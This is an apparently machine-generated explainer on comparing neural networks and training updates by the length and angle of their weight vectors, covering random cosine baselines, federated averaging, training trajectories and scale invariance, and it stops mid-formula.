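# Neural networks as points in weight space: comparing models and updates by direction and magnitude

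## A trained network as a single vector

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called an activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network is stored as a file of these numbers, with a few thousand for a toy network and billions for a large language model.

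A trained network's weights, written out in one row, form a vector, which has a length and a direction like an arrow on paper. Engineers can therefore compare two networks of the same design, or two changes to one network, by measuring the length of each vector and the angle between them. They use such comparisons to look for tampering in models that many parties train together, and to find out whether one model was derived from another. The calculations are easy, but it is much harder to tell what a given length or angle means for a network's behaviour, partly because networks with different vectors can compute exactly the same function.

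### Flattening

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Its numbers sit in two weight matrices and two sets of biases:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\\ 0.5 & 3\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_2=0.5$$

Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one hidden unit. The activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (3, 1), the hidden units equal 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 and 1.5 + 3 + 1 = 5.5, and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 × 5.5 + 0.5 = −3.

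To flatten the network, read the first matrix row by row, append its biases, and go on to the next layer:

$$\theta=(1,\,-2,\,0.5,\,3,\,0,\,1,\,2,\,-1,\,0.5)$$

A network's weight vector lists all its weights and biases in a fixed order, so anyone who knows the network's design can split the vector back into the original matrices exactly. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) builds this vector for image-recognition networks layer by layer, listing each layer's filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image) and then its biases.

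Even a simple network makes a long vector. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs, so the first layer has 784 × 200 weights and 200 biases. The second has 200 × 200 weights and 200 biases, and the output layer has 200 × 10 weights and 10 biases. The network's vector therefore has 199,210 entries. The vector for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has about 1.56 billion.

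Weight space is the space of all weight vectors for one architecture (a fixed design of layers and connections). For the toy network it has nine dimensions, and each point is one setting of the nine numbers. Training moves the network from point to point. An update is the weight vector after some training, whether a single step or a month of training, minus the weight vector before it. It is therefore an arrow from the old point to the new one.

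### Magnitude, direction and distance

The magnitude of a vector $a$ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\lVert a\rVert=\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots+a_n^2}$$

For the toy network the squares add up to 20.5, so the magnitude is about 4.53. The direction of $a$ is $a/\lVert a\rVert$, which is $a$ scaled to length 1. A vector of zeros, such as an update that changes nothing, has no direction.

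The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results: $\langle a,b\rangle=a_1b_1+\dots+a_nb_n$. Cosine similarity is the inner product of their directions,

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying either vector by a positive number leaves it unchanged. One step of plain gradient descent shows the division of labour: the update is the negative gradient (the direction in which the error falls fastest) times a number called the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate doubles the magnitude of that step and leaves its direction alone.

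Distance mixes the two quantities. Expanding the square in every entry gives

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\langle a,b\rangle,$$

and the inner product equals $\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert\cos\varphi$, so this is the law of cosines from school trigonometry, in any number of dimensions. Subtracting $2\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert$ and adding it back separates the two sources of distance:

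$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\underbrace{(\lVert a\rVert-\lVert b\rVert)^2}_{\text{length term}}+\underbrace{2\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert(1-\cos\varphi)}_{\text{angle term}}$$

Small numbers are enough to see it work. Let $a=(1,1,0)$ and compare it with three other vectors.

| Compared with $a=(1,1,0)$ | Magnitudes | Cosine | Length term | Angle term | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=(2,2,0)$ | √2 and 2√2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
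| $c=(1,0,1)$ | √2 and √2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $d=(2,0,2)$ | √2 and 2√2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The vector $b$ is $a$ doubled, while $c$ has the same magnitude as $a$ but points 60 degrees away from it. Both are √2 from $a$, so distance alone doesn't show whether a vector differs from $a$ in magnitude or direction. The vector $d$ also makes a 60-degree angle with $a$, but its angle term is 4 rather than the 2 for $c$, because the same angle puts long vectors further apart than short ones. Dividing each vector by its magnitude first isolates the angle, and the squared distance is then $2(1-\cos\varphi)$.

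The angle also depends on whether we compare whole networks or updates. Suppose two training runs start from the point (10, 10), and one ends at (11, 10) while the other ends at (10, 11). The two weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 220/221, about 0.995, and an angle of roughly 5 degrees. The two updates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. The distance is √2 either way, because subtracting the same starting point from both endpoints doesn't change the difference between them. When the shared starting point is far from the origin, two networks can point in almost the same direction even if their updates were quite different.

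### What the vector leaves out

The nine numbers in $\theta$ define a network only when combined with an architecture. If the toy network used a different activation function, the same $\theta$ would generally give a different function. Two architectures with different numbers of weights give vectors of different dimensions, which have no inner product. Even if the numbers of weights matched, the seventh entry might be an output weight in one network and a bias in the other.

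The order of the entries has to match for the same reason. Reading $W_1$ down its columns instead of along its rows turns the toy vector into (1, 0.5, −2, 3, 0, 1, 2, −1, 0.5). Both vectors describe the same network, but their cosine similarity is 14.25/20.5, or about 0.70, which corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees. Any order works as long as both vectors use it, because changing the order then only rearranges the terms summed in the inner product.

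Researchers who want to compare networks of different designs therefore use something other than the plain vector. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, turned each network into a graph that shows which parts of which weight tables belong together, and trained a single encoder (a network whose input is other networks) to process these graphs. They tested it on 1,200 transformers, the type of network behind language models, in 100 architectures. Within architectures absent from its training, the encoder ranked networks better than the rival methods they tried. However, an encoder outputs learned features, and an angle between those features is not an angle in weight space.

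Defining a model solely by its weight vector also leaves out how it was trained. The vector does not record the training data, the order in which the examples arrived, or the earlier points on the model's path through weight space. It omits the state of the optimiser too, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Popular optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, so two runs can pass through the same point and leave it in different directions. For many published models, an outsider could not recover this information anyway. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that the data behind a fine-tuned model (one given further, specialised training) are often private or too large to inspect. They worked from the update instead, and trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how it has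 changed.

### What can still be read from it

Much of a network's training history leaves traces in its weights. Eilertsen and colleagues provided an early, large demonstration of this. They trained 16,000 small image classifiers and saved each at 20 points, which gave 320,000 weight vectors. They chose each network's training settings at random, including one of five image datasets, three optimisers, four activation functions and four rules for setting the starting weights. The architecture also varied among 13,000 of the networks, while the other 3,000 shared one architecture with 92,868 weights.

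They then trained other networks, which they called meta-classifiers, to predict a setting from a weight vector. On the networks with a shared architecture, Eilertsen and colleagues could predict all but one of the six settings they tested fairly accurately. The exception was batch size (the number of examples per training step). For some settings, much simpler classifiers did nearly as well using only summary statistics, such as means and percentiles, for each layer and type of weight. Evidence of the image collection was strongest in the first layer's filters, and evidence of the optimiser was strongest in the biases of the convolutional layers, which use sliding filters. Meta-classifiers given only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network, still did well, even across architectures.

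The rule for choosing a network's starting weights was easier to detect in the trained weights than the data the network had learned from. This makes it harder to infer behaviour from the vector, because two networks can have plainly different weights due to their training setup and still do much the same job. Eilertsen and colleagues warned that two networks trained with different settings may lie closer together than two trained with the same settings, so they trained classifiers instead of relying on distance.

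The distance between weight vectors seems to indicate which training run a network came from, at least for networks of around 2,000 weights. In *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, Schürholt and Borth (2020) trained 250 copies of each of two tiny architectures, varying only the random seed, and saved every copy after each pass through the data. A clustering method that used only Euclidean distances, and was given the number of runs, correctly sorted all the saved vectors into the 250 runs. It was less accurate at ordering them, recovering about 69% of the steps from one save to the next for the convolutional architecture and 36% for the other. Each run had stayed close to its own starting point, and the runs lay far from one another at almost equal distances. These results are weak grounds for treating distance as a measure of how differently two networks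 behave.

The 2020 work is early research in a field called weight-space learning. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the work that followed: methods that predict a network's accuracy from its weights, search engines for published models, encoders that account for the many weight vectors that compute the same function, and generators that produce new weights. It notes that most of these methods have been tested on small or medium-sized networks. One collection it lists has more than 1.4 million small networks, each encoding a single image, while the transformer collection it describes has ten pretrained models and 240 fine-tuned versions.

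Reading the training data from the weights remains harder than early results might suggest. In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) agree that weights contain information about the data, but say that it competes with noise from the optimiser, differences in settings and the symmetries of weight space. They train one encoder for weights and another for datasets, so that the code for a model aligns with the code for its data, and compare these codes by cosine similarity. This gives the angle a meaning that it lacks in the raw weight space.

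General-purpose language models can now do some of this reading without a specially trained classifier. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave AI agents numerical tools and the weights of other networks, but did not let them run the networks. The ten reading tasks included naming the environment that a small control network had learned to act in, and working out from an update which concept fine-tuning had taught. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. The weights alone can therefore be enough to identify a small network's task, but an agent that analyses whole matrices uses far more information than one length and one angle.

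### Federated learning: many updates from one starting point

Updates matter most where one party has to judge training that it did not see. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model while their data stay where they are. McMahan and colleagues introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging, which most of the studies in the survey *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025) still use. At the start of a round a central server sends the current weight vector $w$ to a random selection of clients. Client $k$ trains it on its own $n_k$ examples, arrives at a new vector $w_k$, and returns either $w_k$ or the update $\Delta_k=w_k-w$. (Usage is loose here: *CARVY-FL* (2026) applies the word "updates" to local models, differences and gradients alike, but an angle between differences is a different thing from an angle between models.) The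 server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k=w+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples held by the selected clients together. The two forms agree because the shares $n_k/n$ add up to 1. If one client with 100 examples returns the update (4, 0) and another with 300 returns (0, 4), the model moves by (1, 3), which is shorter than either update because the two point in different directions. The common starting point is important. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images, the average of the two did better than either if both had begun from the same random weights, and very badly if they had not. Each round of federated averaging gives all its clients the same start, so the server can set their updates side by side and compare lengths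 and angles without ever seeing the data that produced them.

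## What an angle means in millions of dimensions

A server that compares two clients' updates has to know how large a cosine must be to indicate a real similarity, and this depends on the number of dimensions. Two random vectors in a plane can meet at any angle, but in a million dimensions they are almost always within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular. A cosine of 0.05, or about 87 degrees, would therefore be unremarkable in a plane but can be strong evidence that two vectors of a million weights have something in common.

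### The random baseline

Suppose two unit vectors in $d$ dimensions are chosen independently, with every direction equally likely. Rotating both together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate them until one is (1, 0, …, 0), which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) treats as the north pole. If $u$ is the other vector after this rotation, the cosine of the angle is the inner product of $u$ with (1, 0, …, 0), which is $u_1$, the first entry of $u$.

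By symmetry, $u_1$ is negative as often as it is positive, so its mean is 0. Its spread follows from the length of $u$, which is 1, so that $u_1^2+\dots+u_d^2=1$. No axis is special, so all $d$ squares have the same average, which must be $1/d$:

$$E[\cos\varphi]=0,\qquad E[\cos^2\varphi]=E[u_1^2]=\frac{1}{d},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

For the toy network with nine weights, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/3, so an angle of 70 degrees is unremarkable. For a million weights, the standard deviation is 0.001, or about 0.06 degrees either side of 90. For a language model with seven billion weights, it is about 0.000012.

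When $d$ is large, the cosine closely follows a bell curve, and about 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations of zero. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact density, proportional to $(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$ for a cosine of $z$, and uses three standard deviations as its threshold for significance. Its vectors have only 768 entries, so the threshold is 0.108. Some researchers ignore the sign and use the average absolute cosine, $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is about 0.8 standard deviations. This average is 0.0015 for the network of 290,000 weights in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026).

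The threshold for treating a cosine as more than chance has to rise with the number of comparisons. A server with 1,000 updates can form 499,500 pairs, and even if all the updates were random, the largest cosine would probably be nearly five standard deviations above zero. With a million weights, that cosine is only about 0.005. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) worked out how these extreme angles behave as the number of vectors grows in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*.

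The baseline can hold even if the directions aren't perfectly uniform. According to *Axis Tour* (2024), it is enough for the entries to be independent, with zero mean and finite variance, and for no single product of entries to dominate the inner product. Trained networks break these conditions in several ways.

### Uneven sizes and shared means

Some weights are typically much larger than others, and the large ones contribute most of the inner product. Suppose entry $i$ has mean zero and variance $v_i$ in both vectors. The inner product then has variance $\sum_i v_i^2$, while each vector's squared length is about $\sum_i v_i$. Dividing one by the other gives a standard deviation for the cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

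$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

This effective dimension equals $d$ if all the variances are equal and is smaller otherwise. Correlations between entries lower it further. If 1% of a million weights are typically ten times as large as the rest, the effective dimension is only about 39,000, and the standard deviation of the cosine rises from 0.001 to 0.005. A cosine of 0.01 is then only two standard deviations from zero, rather than the ten given by the simple formula. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) uses an effective dimension for the same purpose in quantum computing.

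A shared mean distorts the baseline more, because it moves the centre away from zero. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights, so the simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0002 for the cosine. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) compared two untrained copies with independently chosen random weights and got a cosine of 0.374. They attribute this to the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it and whose scale factors usually all start at one. These layers hold fewer than 0.2% of the weights.

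If two vectors share a fixed part with squared length $S$, and each also has its own random part with squared length $R$, their cosine is about $S/(S+R)$. A cosine of 0.374 therefore means that the shared part makes up about 37% of each vector's squared length. So few weights can make up such a large share because the random weights, though far more numerous, are each tiny.

Subtracting the starting point removes these shared parts, which is a good reason to compare updates. However, updates can also have a part in common. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pushes all updates from the same starting point in the same direction, toward the origin, whatever data the clients have.

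### Comparing layer by layer

The cosine of two whole networks is a weighted sum of the cosines of their layers. If $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the parts of the two vectors that belong to layer $l$, then

$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_l \frac{\lVert a_l\rVert\,\lVert b_l\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}\,\cos(a_l,b_l).$$

A layer's influence on the whole-vector cosine depends on its magnitude in both vectors. Suppose two networks each have one layer of magnitude 10 and one of magnitude 1. The large layers have a cosine of 0.9, and the small ones point in exactly opposite directions. The whole-vector cosine is (100 × 0.9 − 1)/101, or 0.88, and the reversal can't be detected from that number alone.

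These layer weightings can also change during training. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) found that in T5-base, a language model with 220 million weights, the later layers generally grew faster in magnitude than the earlier ones. *Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar bias in averages of updates from fine-tuning vision models on different tasks. When the updates had very uneven magnitudes, their average was closer in direction to the largest ones.

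Measuring one cosine per layer avoids this, but each layer has fewer dimensions and so a wider baseline. For the digit-recognition network with 199,210 weights described earlier, the simple formula gives:

| Part of the network | Entries | Standard deviation of a random cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 199,210 | 0.0022 |
| First-layer weights | 156,800 | 0.0025 |
| Second-layer weights | 40,000 | 0.005 |
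| Output weights | 2,000 | 0.022 |
| Output biases | 10 | 0.32 |

A cosine of 0.03 is about twelve standard deviations from zero for the first-layer weights, but well within the range expected by chance for the output weights. There are only ten output biases, too few to conclude much from their cosine.

Since real layers are uneven too, the formula gives only a rough scale, and a careful comparison needs an empirical baseline: the cosines between networks or updates that have the same architecture and training settings but lack the relationship in question. (Unrelated language models do have cosines near zero, and permuting their units can even give an exact significance test.)

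*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows why the choice of comparison matters. The experimenters froze a language model at several points in its training and computed the steps that the Muon optimiser would take from each point on separate batches of data. They then compared the angles between these steps with the angles between consecutive steps of the real run. In the main stage of training, consecutive steps had an average cosine of about −0.03, while steps from the same frozen point had a positive average cosine. A cosine of −0.03 corresponds to an angle of about 92 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, but even with only a million weights it would be 30 standard deviations from the average for random directions. Feedback probably causes the negative cosine, since each step changes the point from which the optimiser computes the next one.

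### What two perpendicular updates can share

Two updates with a cosine near zero can still produce similar gains on the same task. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a language model with four billion weights using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients, and separately using an evolution strategy, which tries many random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 20.5% to 74.5% with GRPO and to 75.1% with the evolution strategy. The two updates were nearly perpendicular, with magnitudes of 1.00 for GRPO and 87.28 for the evolution strategy.

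If the evolution strategy's update contained the whole GRPO update plus a long random part perpendicular to it, the cosine between the two updates would still be only the ratio of their lengths, 1/87.28, or about 0.011. Hoy and colleagues have a similar theory, that most of the long update is a random walk through directions that barely affect the task. They also tested models on the straight line between the two solutions and found no significant drop in accuracy. The near-right angle therefore reflects how much random movement the evolution strategy added, and is poor evidence that the two methods taught the model different things.

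### The angle depends on the origin

The two training runs from (10, 10) ended with nearly parallel weight vectors but perpendicular updates, because weight vectors start at the origin and updates start at the shared base. After light fine-tuning, the weight vectors are even closer to parallel, while the updates can still be perpendicular.

Suppose a base model has a weight vector $w$ of length 100. Two teams fine-tune copies of it, and each moves its copy by an update of length 1, perpendicular to $w$ and to the other team's update. The models are $w+p$ and $w+q$, and every inner product between $w$, $p$ and $q$ is zero, so

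$$\cos(w+p,\,w+q)=\frac{100^2}{100^2+1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001}\approx 0.9999.$$

The angle between the models is about 0.8 degrees, while the angle between their updates is 90 degrees. The angle between the models would be 0 degrees if the teams had made identical updates, and only 1.15 degrees if they had made exactly opposite ones.

The angle between two models' weight vectors is useful for judging whether their weights are nearly the same, as they usually are after light fine-tuning of one base model. Comparing the updates shows whether two rounds of fine-tuning moved a model in the same direction. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) makes this comparison using "task vectors", which are updates measured from a shared pretrained model.

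Even a shared base can be the wrong origin if the models were trained in sequence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained an eight-billion-weight model in four stages: mathematics, web search, online customer service and instruction following. Measured from the original base, the models after the third and fourth stages had a cosine of 0.98. It was this high because the later model had inherited all the earlier movement, not because customer service and instruction following require similar changes. When Wang and colleagues isolated each stage's own reinforcement learning step, the cosine between any two steps was within 0.004 of zero.

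During the last stage, the model's score on a test of instruction following rose from 41.3 to 84.8, although its total displacement from the base turned by only about 11 degrees. The cosine of 0.004 is more than 300 times the random baseline for eight billion weights, so it may reflect a small component shared by some of the steps rather than pure chance.

A third option is to measure the direction in which training moves the weights. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) trains several branches from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and merges checkpoints along each branch. For each branch, it finds the line along which the merged points vary most, then computes the cosines between these lines.

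### Angles along a training run

The same choices arise when researchers ask how straight a training run is. Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, saved a network's weights at regular intervals, treated each checkpoint as a vector from the origin, and computed the cosine between every pair. They call the average of these cosines the mean directional similarity. It is 1 if the weight vector changes only in length, and falls as the vector turns.

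In their main vision experiment, they trained ResNet50 for 90 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Saving the weights before training and after each epoch gave 91 checkpoints. They repeated the run without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and without weight decay.

| Training settings | Mean directional similarity | Test accuracy |
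|---|---|---|
| Momentum and weight decay | 0.764 | 76.0% |
| No momentum | 0.901 | 72.6% |
| No weight decay | 0.931 | 70.9% |
| Neither | 0.979 | 68.7% |

The network whose direction changed least was the least accurate, but a larger change isn't always a good sign. When Singh and colleagues assigned random labels to a growing share of the training images, the similarity fell steadily, because the network's direction had to change more to memorise those labels.

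They also studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They used every fourth checkpoint, or 39 per model.

| Pythia model (weights) | Mean directional similarity |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.650 |
| 70 million | 0.672 |
| 160 million | 0.678 |
| 410 million | 0.726 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.759 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.786 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.818 |
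| 12 billion | 0.815 |

Singh and colleagues explain the rise from 0.65 to 0.82 by how weights scale with layer width, rather than by larger models learning in a simpler way. In a layer with $n$ units, the initial weights are typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, but training can change them by only about $1/n$ if the layer's outputs are to stay stable. The changes are therefore smaller than the initial weights by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. A wider network can learn a great deal while its weight vector hardly turns, like the base of length 100 in the example above. The argument is exact only in the limit of infinite width, but it means that some of the trend comes from measuring from the origin.

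Measuring from the initial weights removes that effect but requires a new baseline. Consider a random walk that takes equal steps, each perpendicular to all the others, as random steps in high dimensions nearly are. After $s$ steps its distance from the start is $\sqrt s$, and after $t$ steps it is $\sqrt t$. The two positions share their first $s$ steps, so for $s<t$ their cosine is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt s\,\sqrt t}=\sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}.$$

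Averaged over all pairs, this comes to 2/3. A run can therefore have a mean directional similarity of 0.67, measured from its start, without moving in a consistent direction. Singh and colleagues' ResNet50 runs with another optimiser, AdamW, scored between 0.81 and 0.985 on this measure. Shrinking step sizes could explain part of the excess, since they also raise the random walk's score. But when Singh and colleagues simulated a random walk with the same schedule of step sizes as their main ResNet50 run, the trained networks still kept a more consistent direction than the random walk did.

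The random walk also weakens an older piece of evidence that the direction of the weights converges. The 2020 study of norm growth found that, across 104 checkpoints of T5-base, the cosine between each checkpoint and the next quickly approached 1 while the magnitude grew with the square root of time, and it presented this as a sign of convergence. A random walk from the origin does both, yet its direction never converges, since the positions after $t$ and $2t$ steps are 45 degrees apart however large $t$ is. Comparing checkpoints that are far apart in training is a better test of convergence. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that a long random walk in high dimensions has most of its variance in a few directions, so a smooth, simple curve in a two-dimensional plot of a training run is weak evidence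 of structure.

At a finer scale, training zigzags. In the ResNet50 runs, the angle between one epoch's net update and the next was more than 90 degrees for much of training. A single weight $x$ with loss $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$ shows how this can happen. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent changes $x$ by $-\eta\lambda x$, and the next change is $(1-\eta\lambda)$ times the previous one. If the curvature $\lambda$ is large enough that $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 1, this factor is negative and the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum. In flatter directions, where $\eta\lambda$ is below 1, it keeps moving the same way. The angles became acute for a while after each cut in the learning rate, as expected with a smaller $\eta$.

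These zigzags were small compared with the whole weight vector. After about epoch 30, the angle between ResNet50's current and initial weights barely changed, though the weights kept moving. These small later changes still had a large effect on accuracy. Singh and colleagues showed this by freezing all the weights except the 0.18% in the normalisation layers. Freezing from the start gave an accuracy of about 6.4%. Freezing from epoch 30 left accuracy about 10% below that of the fully trained network, and freezing from epoch 60 gave 73.2%.

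Within a run, checkpoints separated by a larger angle also tend to differ more in behaviour. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that checkpoints from one run had similar weights and predictions, while predictions differed much more between separate runs. *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) describes networks with normalisation and weight decay whose training repeatedly became unstable and then recovered. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the cosine with an earlier checkpoint fell to about 0.5 over several such cycles. Combining the predictions of checkpoints from different cycles gave fewer errors than a single network, so the checkpoints differed in their errors as well as their weights.

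## When the length of a weight vector matters

Changing the direction of a network's weight vector usually changes what the network does. The effect of changing only the length depends on the architecture. The outputs may stay exactly the same, the network may give the same answers with more or less confidence, or its answers may change. Even when length doesn't affect a trained network's outputs, it affects how far each further training step turns the vector. In 2026 several research groups designed optimisers based on this effect.

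### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier without a bias gives an input $x$ the score $\langle w,x\rangle$ and labels $x$ "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number multiplies every score by that number, so the signs and labels stay the same.

The angle between two such classifiers, $w$ and $v$, has an exact meaning if the inputs are isotropic, which means that every direction is equally likely. Both scores depend only on the part of $x$ that lies in the plane containing $w$ and $v$, and this part is equally likely to point any way in that plane. The label from $w$ is "yes" for all directions within 90 degrees of $w$, which is half the plane, and the same goes for $v$. If the angle between $w$ and $v$ is $\varphi$, one half-plane is the other turned by $\varphi$. The labels then differ in two wedges, each of angle $\varphi$, and the fraction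 of inputs on which the classifiers disagree is

$$\frac{2\varphi}{2\pi}=\frac{\varphi}{\pi}.$$

Classifiers 60 degrees apart disagree on a third of inputs, and perpendicular ones disagree on half.

Real inputs are rarely isotropic, and two pairs of classifiers separated by the same angle can then disagree on very different fractions of inputs. Suppose an input has two independent, normally distributed features with mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1. The classifiers (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so the formula gives 25% disagreement. Measuring the first feature in units of ten makes the inputs isotropic and turns the classifiers into (10, 0) and (10, 1), which are 5.7 degrees apart and disagree on 3% of inputs. The classifiers (0, 1) and (1, 1) are also 45 degrees apart, but the same change of units turns them into (0, 1) and (10, 1), which disagree on 47%.

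The length of a weight vector $w$ matters if the classifier outputs a probability. Logistic regression converts a score $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 1 means 73%. Doubling $w$ raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. Length also matters if there is a bias $b$, because the boundary between "yes" and "no" lies at a distance of $|b|/\lVert w\rVert$ from the origin. Doubling $w$ but not $b$ halves that distance and changes the labels of inputs between the old and new boundaries.

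### Length as confidence

Deep ReLU networks without biases behave in a similar way. For any positive $c$, ReLU$(cz)=c\,$ReLU$(z)$. If we multiply all the weights by $c$, the first layer's outputs grow by a factor of $c$. The second layer applies weights that are $c$ times as large to inputs that are $c$ times as large, so its outputs grow by $c^2$. After $L$ layers,

$$f(c\theta;x)=c^L f(\theta;x).$$

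A classifier of this kind picks the class with the largest output, so multiplying all its weights by the same positive number changes its confidence but not its labels. In a network with three layers, doubling the weights multiplies every output by $2^3=8$. Suppose the original outputs for a photograph are 1 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". Softmax, the usual conversion to probabilities, exponentiates each output and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives "cat" a probability of 62%. Doubling the weights raises the outputs to 8 and 4, and the probability of "cat" to 98%. Halving the original weights lowers it to 52%.

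This change therefore doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect the loss. The standard loss for classifiers is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, doubling the weights lowers the loss from 0.47 to 0.02. If it shows a dog, the loss rises from 0.97 to 4.02. A network that already classifies all its training examples correctly can keep reducing its loss on them by lengthening its weight vector, without changing any predicted label. Length can also fall as a side effect of other operations, such as averaging two models whose weight vectors point in different directions.

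The rule fails when a network has biases, as the toy network shows. For the input (0.4, 0), its hidden units equal 0.4 and 1.2, and its output is 2 × 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.1. Doubling all nine numbers gives hidden units of 0.8 and 2.4 and an output of 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 2.4 + 1 = −0.6. If the sign of the output decides the label, the label changes even though the weight vector's direction does not. This happens because the two layers of weights together multiply the signal by four, while the output bias only doubles. Multiplying that bias by four as well gives an output of 0.4, four times the original. In general, when the weights are multiplied by $c$, the biases of layer $l$ have to be multiplied by $c^l$ to preserve the labels, which changes the direction of the vector.

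### Weights whose scale cancels out

Modern networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a group of signals by their overall size. If a weight matrix $W$ feeds directly into such a layer, doubling $W$ doubles the signals and the division cancels the change. The loss then satisfies

$$\mathcal L(cW)=\mathcal L(W)\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

This property is scale invariance, and it has two consequences for the gradient. As $c$ varies, $cW$ moves along a straight line from the origin, and the loss is constant along that line. Its derivative with respect to $c$ is therefore zero, and at $c=1$ the chain rule gives

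$$\langle\nabla\mathcal L(W),\,W\rangle=0.$$

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating the same identity with respect to $W$ instead gives $c\,\nabla\mathcal L(cW)=\nabla\mathcal L(W)$, or

$$\nabla\mathcal L(cW)=\frac1c\,\nabla\mathcal L(W).$$

The gradient is inversely proportional to the length of the weight vector. A longer vector must move farther to change direction by the same angle, so the loss changes less per unit of distance.

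A function of two weights, $\mathcal L(w)=w_1/\lVert w\rVert$, illustrates both results. At (3, 4) its value is 0.6 and its gradient is (0.128, −0.096), whose inner product with (3, 4) is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. At (6, 8) the value is still 0.6, and the gradient is (0.064, −0.048), half as long.

Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, checked whether the gradient was perpendicular to the weights in a small language model partway through training. The average cosine between the two across 24 weight matrices was 0.0000 in one run and −0.0003 in another. These values fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because unrelated random vectors with this many entries are also nearly perpendicular. Some of the matrices had 384 × 1,536 entries (about 590,000), and the cosine between random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of only 0.0013. Rescaling a matrix and measuring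 the change in loss would be a more direct test.

### The angle turned per step

Since only direction affects the loss here, the useful measure of a training step is the angle by which it turns the weights. Write the step as

$$W_{t+1}=\alpha W_t-\eta U_t,$$

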